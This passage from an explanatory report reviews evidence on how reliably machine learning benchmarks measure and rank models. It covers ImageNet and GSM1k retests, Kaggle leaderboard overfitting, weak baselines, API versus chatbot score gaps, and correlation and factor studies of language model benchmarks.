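Here μ is the average difficulty, σ is the spread of difficulty, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose two classifiers have values of 1.28 and 1.64 inside the outer brackets, which give accuracies of 90% and 95%. If harder photographs lower both values by 0.5, the accuracies become 78% and 87%. The gap grows from five points to nine, though neither classifier's skill has changed.

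The level of a score also depended on small choices by the test's builders. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. When they kept only the ten photographs per category that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test, rather than 12 points lower as on their first new set. All the labels were correct in each version.

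*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the original drop. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select a photograph. Some of the new photographs seemed to match the originals only because their estimates were too high by chance, and they were really harder to recognise. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained.

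### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set is never quite the same as the original. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids this problem by scoring each entrant's predictions on two parts of a single test set, usually split at random. Scores on the public part appear on a leaderboard during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. With a random split, neither part is systematically harder, so a consistent fall from public to private scores would suggest that entrants had fitted their models to the public part.

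*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, looking most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap between public and private scores was small, and private scores were higher about as often as lower. The other five had larger gaps, but three of them had a public or private test set of 209 items or fewer, one used brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers of the fifth had not split the data properly. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, usually worth less than one point.

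A drop of less than a point can still change who wins. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their study because many entrants have nearly equal scores, so luck alone can reorder them. In a competition with close to 2,000 participants to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), that team had said it adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. But the eventual winner's lead persisted when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data.

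*MS MARCO* (2021) reports a similar check on a leaderboard for search engines. The system ranked first on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on a private set, depending on the metric. But the private set had only 45 queries, and on such a small retest a top-ranked system can be expected to drop a few places even without overfitting, because its rank can't improve.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which reviews 15 years of competitions, shows several in which public and private scores diverged widely. It selected these competitions for the size of the gap, so they are evidence that large gaps occur but not that they are common.

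### Fresh questions for language models

The ImageNet researchers knew what data their models had been trained on, but outsiders rarely know this about language models. Testing language models on new questions is therefore a check for contamination as well as for excessive tuning.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. People wrote all of them without help from language models, and the researchers kept the new set, GSM1k, private. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, another group solved slightly more new problems than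 old ones, so if a model scores lower on GSM1k, the reason is probably not that its problems are harder.

Of 63 models, 17 scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K by more than chance would easily explain, and the largest drop was 8 points. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. The strongest models lost almost nothing, and the top seven on GSM8K were also the top seven on GSM1k. Rankings changed more lower down, where a small mathematics model called Math-Shepherd fell from 12th place to 20th.

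Microsoft's Phi models were among those that Zhang and colleagues considered most overfitted, yet the gains from their upgrades carried over almost completely from the original test to the new one.

| Upgrade | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 to Phi-2 | 24.2 points | 23.0 points |
| Phi-2 to Phi-3 Mini | 22.2 points | 24.4 points |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 26.5 points | 26.2 points |

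All three Phi models scored 4 to 6 points too high on the public test, so the excess largely cancels out when one version is compared with the next. But the gains between these versions were very large, and the retest, with about 1,200 problems, was too small to confirm or refute a gain of two or three points.

The instructions and worked examples given to a model can affect its score more than whether the questions are new. DeepSeekMath scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard set and 76.0% with a different one. Automated grading relies on answers being in a particular format, so a model can lose marks for correct answers. A retest has to use the same set for the old and new problems, as this one did, but the result may still depend on which set the researchers choose. DeepSeekMath scored 3 points higher on the new problems than on GSM8K with the first set, and 6 points lower with the second.

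By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so the test no longer separates leading models. The largest recent study of the same question is *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026). It analysed the answers of 47 models to questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. For each benchmark, the models answered the original questions, reworded versions of them, and newly generated questions of the same kind.

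The 47 models' ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with their ranking on the reworded questions and at 0.972 with their ranking on the new ones. These correlations correspond to typical shifts of about one place on the reworded questions and three on the new ones. Some of the larger shift is probably due to chance, because the new questions are a different sample.

Because a stable ranking would mean little if the method couldn't detect contamination, Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. When they switched from original to reworded GSM8K problems, one of these models fell 17 places and another fell 10. A model trained only on GSM8K's official practice problems did not fall. A model trained on reworded questions can do well on the reworded test too, but the newly generated questions exposed such models.

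The title's other claim, that contamination inflates scores, has weaker support for the 47 public models. Scores may fall after rewording only because the new wording is harder. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best ending to a passage, even models with no deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Subtracting this shift lets Xiao and Cheng compare models with one another, but it also removes any inflation that all the models share.

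All 47 are older models with downloadable weights. They range from weak to fairly strong, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The leading commercial models are closer in ability, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have had equal exposure to the tests.

Unequal exposure to test questions can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on them, ahead of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini led by 81% to 74%. The researchers deliberately built an extreme case, and the 7-point lead is uncertain because it rests on only 100 questions.

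Small retests can also produce rank changes that don't reflect real differences between models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on about 100 MMLU questions in their original wording and in two rewritten forms. GPT-4o rose from fourth place to second on the first rewritten form, but on the second all six models returned to their original order. GPT-4o had also written both new versions, which may have given it an advantage. Another model scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the marking may have been faulty.

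### How weak baselines create apparent gains

New data can confirm that one system is better than another without showing why. Most research papers go further and credit the improvement to a new method. To support that claim, researchers compare the new method with an older one, called the baseline, and the result depends on how much effort they put into each.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and changing their settings moves accuracy up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 50 settings for the new method, keeps the best, and runs the old method once with an average setting. The new method will come out about 4.5 points ahead. This lead would also appear on new data, unlike one that came from lucky test items. But it came from tuning, and the old method would have improved as much with the same tuning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by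 Lipton and Steinhardt, criticises papers that credit a new design for gains that came from tuning.

A baseline can also be weak because researchers picked a poor system to beat. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected a decade of published results on standard collections for testing search engines. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. But the baselines were often worse than the median system in the original public evaluations, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system there. If the best old system scores 0.30 and every new paper raises a baseline from 0.22 to 0.25, every paper reports a gain but the best score in the field is still 0.30.

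Ten years later, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise for neural networks in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They added five recent neural methods to a strong conventional search system, and one produced a significant improvement. Some of the reported gains were therefore real, but readers could not have identified them from the original papers.

Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers had bought, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a larger 2021 follow-up, they and a colleague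 found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

The researchers could not properly retest 11 of the 18 methods because they could not obtain working code or suitable data, so it would be wrong to say that 17 failed. Some of those 11 may have been good, although the published evidence gave little reason to rely on them.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, and papers often claimed more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that some newer methods had used larger networks than the old ones, and that researchers had often tuned on the test data. They retested old and new methods with the same network and used the same automated search to choose each method's settings, without using the test data. Under these conditions, the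 newer methods were marginally better at best.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published variants of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in one shared program. Most did not meaningfully improve results. The comparison may have been unfair to the variants, because Narang and colleagues used fixed settings developed for the standard design. A few modifications helped, including changes to the activation function and to the way the network rescales its internal values, and developers of later models such as Llama adopted changes of both kinds.

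Unequal tuning has remained a problem in language model research. Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training, trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned ten optimizers, including AdamW, and found that the advantage was smaller than claimed. It also shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times AdamW's speed for the largest models they tried. A speedup of that size is still valuable when training costs millions of dollars.

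These studies don't show how often gains hold up in general, because the researchers chose fields where they already suspected weak comparisons, and each study defined success differently. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, which summarizes several such surveys, therefore concludes only that some of the reported progress may be illusory.

### The same model in a chatbot

Researchers usually test a commercial model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send text to the model and receive a reply. Most people instead use a chatbot product, which adds hidden instructions and other software between the user and the model, so a score from the API may not reflect the chatbot's performance.

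In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface. The systems included GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six covered general abilities such as mathematics and knowledge, and the other three covered social bias, factual reliability and the tendency to side with the user. Each system received each question five times by each route, in a fresh chat with memory and personalisation switched off.

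Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. All seven systems averaged higher through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For comparison, the API scores of two successive GPT versions differed by about 4.5 points on average. Results on individual tests varied much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chatbot on the test of siding with the user, while some other systems scored higher in the chatbot on particular tests.

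The API and chatbot rankings also differed, with an average correlation within each benchmark of only 0.52. In two cases, systems from the same company swapped places.

| Benchmark | System | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
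| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The rankings disagreed most where the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. A buyer can therefore expect a large API lead to carry over to the chatbot, but not a lead of one or two points. On BBQ, such a small lead would be doubtful even between systems tested through the same route, because the study used only 200 of the benchmark's questions, which gives a score of 92% a standard error of about 1.9 points.

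To find the cause, Wang and colleagues added versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions, published by other people, to their API requests. The API answers then varied between attempts about as much as the chatbots' did, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. Adjusting how randomly the models chose words or how long they reasoned did not explain the gap either. The companies may run slightly different models in the chatbots and the API, which outsiders can't check.

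To make the comparison fair, the researchers switched off web search and other tools where they could, and told Gemini not to search. Users normally have these tools, which could more than make up for a loss of 3.4 points on factual questions, so the study doesn't show that chatbots are worse than APIs in everyday use. The study found that an API score can be several points higher or lower than the chatbot's.

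### Whether rankings are steadier than scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who took part in the Kaggle study, has made the best-known case that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. Hardt wrote a book on the subject, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the essay, Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over surprisingly well between similar datasets, while accuracies don't. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, quotes Hardt describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it online for everyone to use repeatedly. By the usual theory this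 should have failed, yet the field progressed anyway.

The rebuilt ImageNet test supports this position, and so does an experiment called ImageNot. Researchers assembled a dataset of the same size from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs came out in the same order. (Hardt also says that better ImageNet models do better on many other image datasets, which is a claim about transfer to different tasks.)

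Rankings are steadier than scores because anything that affects every model equally doesn't change their order. In the ImageNet period, competitors mostly trained their models on the same photographs, so differences in preparation were small. Companies now choose their own training data, and Hardt accepts that this threatens the validity of rankings.

Hardt also says the old stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models join, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of about 1.7. B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores instead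 of the places would prevent this reversal, but then a task with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.

The later retests partly support Hardt and partly go further. Xiao and Cheng found stable rankings among 47 language models, even though the models' developers had used different training data. The comparison of APIs and chatbots found unstable rankings among seven close competitors. Much of this difference is explained by how widely the models in each comparison varied in ability. Yet even among Recht and colleagues' ImageNet models, whose accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, the model that ranked first on the old photographs came third on the new ones, though the top scores were practically equal.

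Hardt's proposed remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific practice material before testing, so that none benefits from a head start. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries a version that needs no separate training data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, before this adaptation, but the two rankings agreed much more closely afterwards. The adapted ranking is useful to a researcher who wants to know which model has the most potential, or to a company that plans to train a model on its own data. A company that will use the model as supplied needs the ranking from before the adaptation, because its employees will benefit from any preparation the model has already had for their kind of work.

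## Correlation studies: whether scores predict results on other tasks

Retesting models on new photographs or new arithmetic problems keeps the task the same, but most readers of a benchmark table want to use a model for something else. To find out whether a score helps these readers, researchers measure many models on the benchmark and on a separate outcome, then calculate how well the score predicts the outcome. The outcome is nearly always another test, so these studies provide little direct evidence about how models perform in people's work.

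### Rank correlation, size and family

A score of 60% can be excellent on one test and poor on another, so researchers usually compare the order of the models. They rank the models on each test and take d, the difference between a model's two places. For n models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models keep their order on a second test, except that first and second swap places and so do fourth and fifth. Four models each move by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. The result is very uncertain when a study covers few models. If a study of 23 models finds a correlation of 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from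 about 0.1 to 0.75.

A high correlation can also have an uninteresting cause. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so any two tests will tend to agree if the models differ a lot in size. Partial correlation removes this effect. If r(b,o) is the correlation between benchmark and outcome, and r(b,s) and r(o,s) are their correlations with size, then

partial correlation = (r(b,o) − r(b,s) × r(o,s)) / √((1 − r(b,s)²)(1 − r(o,s)²)).

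If model size correlates at 0.8 with each of two tests that have nothing else in common, scores on the two tests will correlate at 0.64, and their partial correlation controlling for size will be zero.

Models from one family cause a similar problem because they share a developer, a design and much of their training data. Ten versions of one model provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. A researcher can control for family too, or check whether a pattern found in some families predicts results in another family.

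Whether a study needs to control for model size depends on the claim. Someone who says that a benchmark measures common sense has to show that it measures more than size. A buyer who only wants the best model can use a score that predicts results because it tracks size, but it will help little in choosing between two models of the same size.

### ImageNet and other image datasets

Image recognition has the longest history of such studies. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and flowers. When they fine-tuned the networks, which means continuing their training on the new pictures, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on the other datasets. When they left the networks unchanged and trained only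 a simple classifier on their output, the correlation was 0.99.

The correlation of 0.99 held only when all 16 networks were trained the same way. With the versions that developers had published, it was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four choices in the training procedure. These choices could raise ImageNet accuracy slightly, by less than one point, but they lowered accuracy on the other datasets when the networks were used without further training. That drop was about as large as the one from replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst.

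Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) later reached a different conclusion about newer designs in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They tuned 19 networks for six practical tasks and fitted a line to those with ImageNet accuracies above 70%.

| Task | Change per 10-point ImageNet gain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points | 0.26 |
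| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 points | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 points | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 points | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 points | 0.05 |

We can learn little about ImageNet from the satellite result, because nearly all the networks already scored above 98.5% and had almost no room to improve. The eye disease task had more room. The best entry in a public competition scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. Fang and colleagues used larger images, extra training data and more varied training pictures to raise the score of an older network, ResNet-50, to 0.896, a gain of at least 0.03. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design with higher ImageNet accuracy, reached 0.890 with similar changes, so better training for the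 task helped more than a better ImageNet network.

The two studies covered a similar range of ImageNet accuracy, so a narrower range doesn't explain the disagreement. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the number of categories, the amount of training data and the size of the networks. When they repeated the earlier test on CIFAR-10, they found the same strong correlation.

The researchers think the difference is due to where the pictures came from. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, like ImageNet's pictures, while scientists, doctors and farmers' advisers had collected the new ones for particular jobs. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since newer networks still helped somewhat with the camera-trap and protein pictures, which didn't come from the web either. For five of the six tasks, a network's average result on the other practical tasks helped predict its performance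 beyond what its ImageNet accuracy could. Gains that carried over to ImageNet's rebuilt test set, which has the same categories and source of pictures, could therefore still be almost no help to a clinic.

### Commonsense benchmarks and eight related tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked the same question about common sense in language models. They tested 23 models from six families, ranging in size from 1 to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their benchmarks were WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and revised versions of all four in which researchers had tried to fix known faults. The outcomes were results on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding an indirect request or working out what a character wrongly believes.

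Benchmark scores predicted only a few of the outcomes well. The clearest positive correlations were with False Beliefs, the task about mistaken characters, and TRIP, which tests whether the events in a story are physically possible. Some correlations with tasks about implied meaning were negative. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on an outcome by six places. For 23 models, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so a buyer who picked a model by its commonsense score would often have done little better than chance.

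Fixing the benchmarks didn't make their scores better predictors of results on other tasks, though cleaner questions are still worth having. Three of the revisions left the ranking of models largely unchanged. The fourth, a rewording of WinoGrande called WinoWhat, changed the ranking, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original.

After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests of other abilities, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that the links are unreal, because 23 results are few for so many controls. After accounting for six families, size and other abilities, a partial correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 to pass even an ordinary significance test.

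A second analysis was more favourable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. They measured success with R², the share of the variation between models that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and falls below zero when they are worse than guessing the average every time. For False Beliefs, size and the other abilities alone gave an R² of about −0.28, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. Commonsense scores therefore contained some information about these two tasks that size and the other abilities did not. For sarcasm and for a task about speakers' emotions, R² stayed below zero whatever they added to the formula.

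Some of the weak results may come from the outcome tests. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and no benchmark could predict such a noisy ranking well. The researchers also had the models pick the most probable of a set of fixed answers, while most people ask a model to write a reply.

Overall, benchmark scores correlated slightly less with results on tasks of the same kind than with results on tasks of a different kind. If the benchmarks measured separate kinds of common sense, Social IQA should have best predicted results on the social tasks, and Physical IQA results on the physical ones.

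### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai and colleagues found the same problem with labels in a larger study of 56 benchmarks. The open models among the 53 they tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format had distorted the results, then compared the model rankings on the other 48.

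Among tests of ability, model rankings on a reasoning benchmark were about as similar to those on a knowledge benchmark as to those on another reasoning benchmark. The rankings barely separated reasoning from knowledge, although the two labels suggest that a buyer could choose a model that is strong in reasoning but weak in knowledge.

Among safety benchmarks for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many correlations between tests with the same label were close to zero or negative. The tests may be poor, or a label like "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. In one bias test, a model uses details that include race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and differences between groups lower its score. A model that has learned more about real inequality may score worse, and results on this test were more closely related to results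 on knowledge tests than to those on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format had about twice as much effect on how well two benchmarks agreed as sharing a subject. The formats were multiple choice, written answers with an exact solution, and written answers graded by a language model. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, sharing a subject no longer made two benchmarks agree more. A ranking from multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to which model writes the best answers on the same subject.

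### Evidence for a general factor

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a score can help predict other results even when the test doesn't measure the ability it is named for. In its data insight on benchmark correlations, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would produce such correlations. It usually finds one large factor in language model benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, using a related method. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming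 test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a single scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The method uses the values that best fit all the published scores. Because some models have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations.

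Ho and colleagues checked their scale, which combines many benchmarks, against time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate. The scale predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. A line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and the R² for SWE-bench Verified was negative.

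The high R² calls for some caution because capability scores and time horizons both rose steadily over the years. In *benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two tests that cover a long period. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between models released within a few months of each other.

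Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026. Across 96 model versions with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. About half of the variation in that factor was associated with the models' release dates. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

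Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. For each one, a model's average on the other 11 tests accounted for 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. This small improvement disappeared with a different prediction method. A general score therefore predicts performance on a new test of professional work well, although the other 11 tests included the remaining three professional benchmarks, which made prediction easier.

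### Separating ability from size

Researchers know the number of parameters in many open models, so they can estimate how much of the general factor reflects size. Kearns used results on 19 sets of language and reasoning problems from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore accounted for some of the agreement, but models of the same size also differed consistently across many tests.

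Kearns then built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of several hidden abilities, which produce the scores, with some measurement error. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same results, one factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Adding size doesn't seem to have caused this change, because a version without it gave almost the same three shares. That version kept another of Kearns's changes, an adjustment for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%. The number of abilities a researcher finds can therefore depend on a technical choice such as this adjustment.

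To test whether the abilities were useful, Kearns left out one set of problems at a time and used the other sets to predict the highest-scoring fifth of results on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new method, 1.47 with an existing method that also combines several scores, and 3.56 with model size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set of problems. The much larger advantage over size alone is better evidence that benchmark scores contain information about models that their size doesn't.

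### Choosing weights to match preferences

An average across benchmarks counts every question equally, including those that have nothing to do with what a user wants. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to learn better weights. They had the answers of 4,364 models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, and a separate ranking of the models by how helpful or honest their replies were. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a model's marks on the questions, its new score is

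s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

For each pair of models in which A ranks above B by preference, the program adjusts the weights w to reduce log(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), a penalty that is small when A's new score is well above B's. Arena uses the same mathematics to turn votes into ratings, but here the ratings must be computed from benchmark answers.

Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with more than 30 billion parameters, reweighting raised the score's rank correlation with one helpfulness ranking from 0.33, for the ordinary average, to 0.71. The share of model pairs ranked in the right order rose from 60.5% to 76.5%. Using only the most relevant of 52 individual tasks gave a correlation of 0.50, which is nearly half of the improvement without any reweighting. With a different helpfulness ranking, reweighting raised the correlation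 from 0.05 to only 0.39.

Gutierrez and colleagues did not ask users to compare these models. They simulated preferences with reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answer a person (or, for honesty, the language model GPT-4) would prefer. Their best results required about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of only 20 models worked as well, but the researchers could identify them only after seeing the results. A company that already has a reliable ranking of so many models has little need for a benchmark to choose among them, although the weights could help it judge the next release.

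### Models tuned for SWE-bench

Most correlation studies compare different models. To test whether a benchmark gain carries over, researchers need to know how a model's other results change when a developer raises its score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that other teams had made by training Alibaba's open Qwen models on records of AI agents resolving software issues. The training had raised their reported scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points.

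Shibaev and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company JetBrains, built three new tests from Django, the project that supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model had to write a missing method (a named block of code) from its description, finish a half-written one, or find and repair one the researchers had broken. Django's own tests then checked the result. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench, whose problems don't depend on an existing project.

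Across the seven models and four tests, 10 of the 28 scores were higher than those of the original Qwen models and 18 were lower. Six of the seven models got better at writing a missing method, by up to 4.7 points, but six got worse at finishing a method and six got worse at repairing one. Many of the differences were small compared with the standard error, which is about 2.5 points for a test with 359 tasks. Four of the models also came from the same original, so if that original's score on one test was low by chance, all four would appear to have improved.

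When the team trained Qwen models on each of its own three tasks, scores on the trained task again rose, by 5 to 23 points, while 13 of 18 scores on the other tests fell.

The study shows that a model can gain 30 points on SWE-bench Verified with little or no improvement in other programming work, even on the same project. But the results don't prove that training on software issues is useless. The seven models had learned to work inside a scaffold, while the new tests gave them one attempt without any tools. One small model fell from 53% to 6% at writing methods, partly because it no longer followed the instructions about how to answer. A company that wants only an issue-fixing agent might still prefer a tuned model. None of the original models had more than 32 billion parameters, and a leading developer that trains a much larger model on many kinds of work at once may get broader gains.

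### How both findings can be true

A few rows from the same study show why a general factor and a narrow gain don't contradict each other. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent, tuned from it | 19.0 | 54.9 | 41.2 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
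| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B, tuned from it | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |

The original 32-billion-parameter model beats the original 7-billion-parameter one on all five tests, by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 9 to 30 points on the other four. Larger models have learned more of everything, as have new generations trained on more and better data, and these differences produce the general factor.

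Tuning the small model on software issues raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 17 points, putting it well ahead of the original large model. The large model was still much better on every other test. A reader who knew only that programming scores usually rise together would have chosen the small model, which was worse for most of these tasks.

Leading models also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, describes a second factor, much smaller than general capability, that fits these results: models that are good at working as agents tend to be weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. The evidence for this factor is borderline,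 but such differences may determine which of several models with similar general ability suits a particular job.

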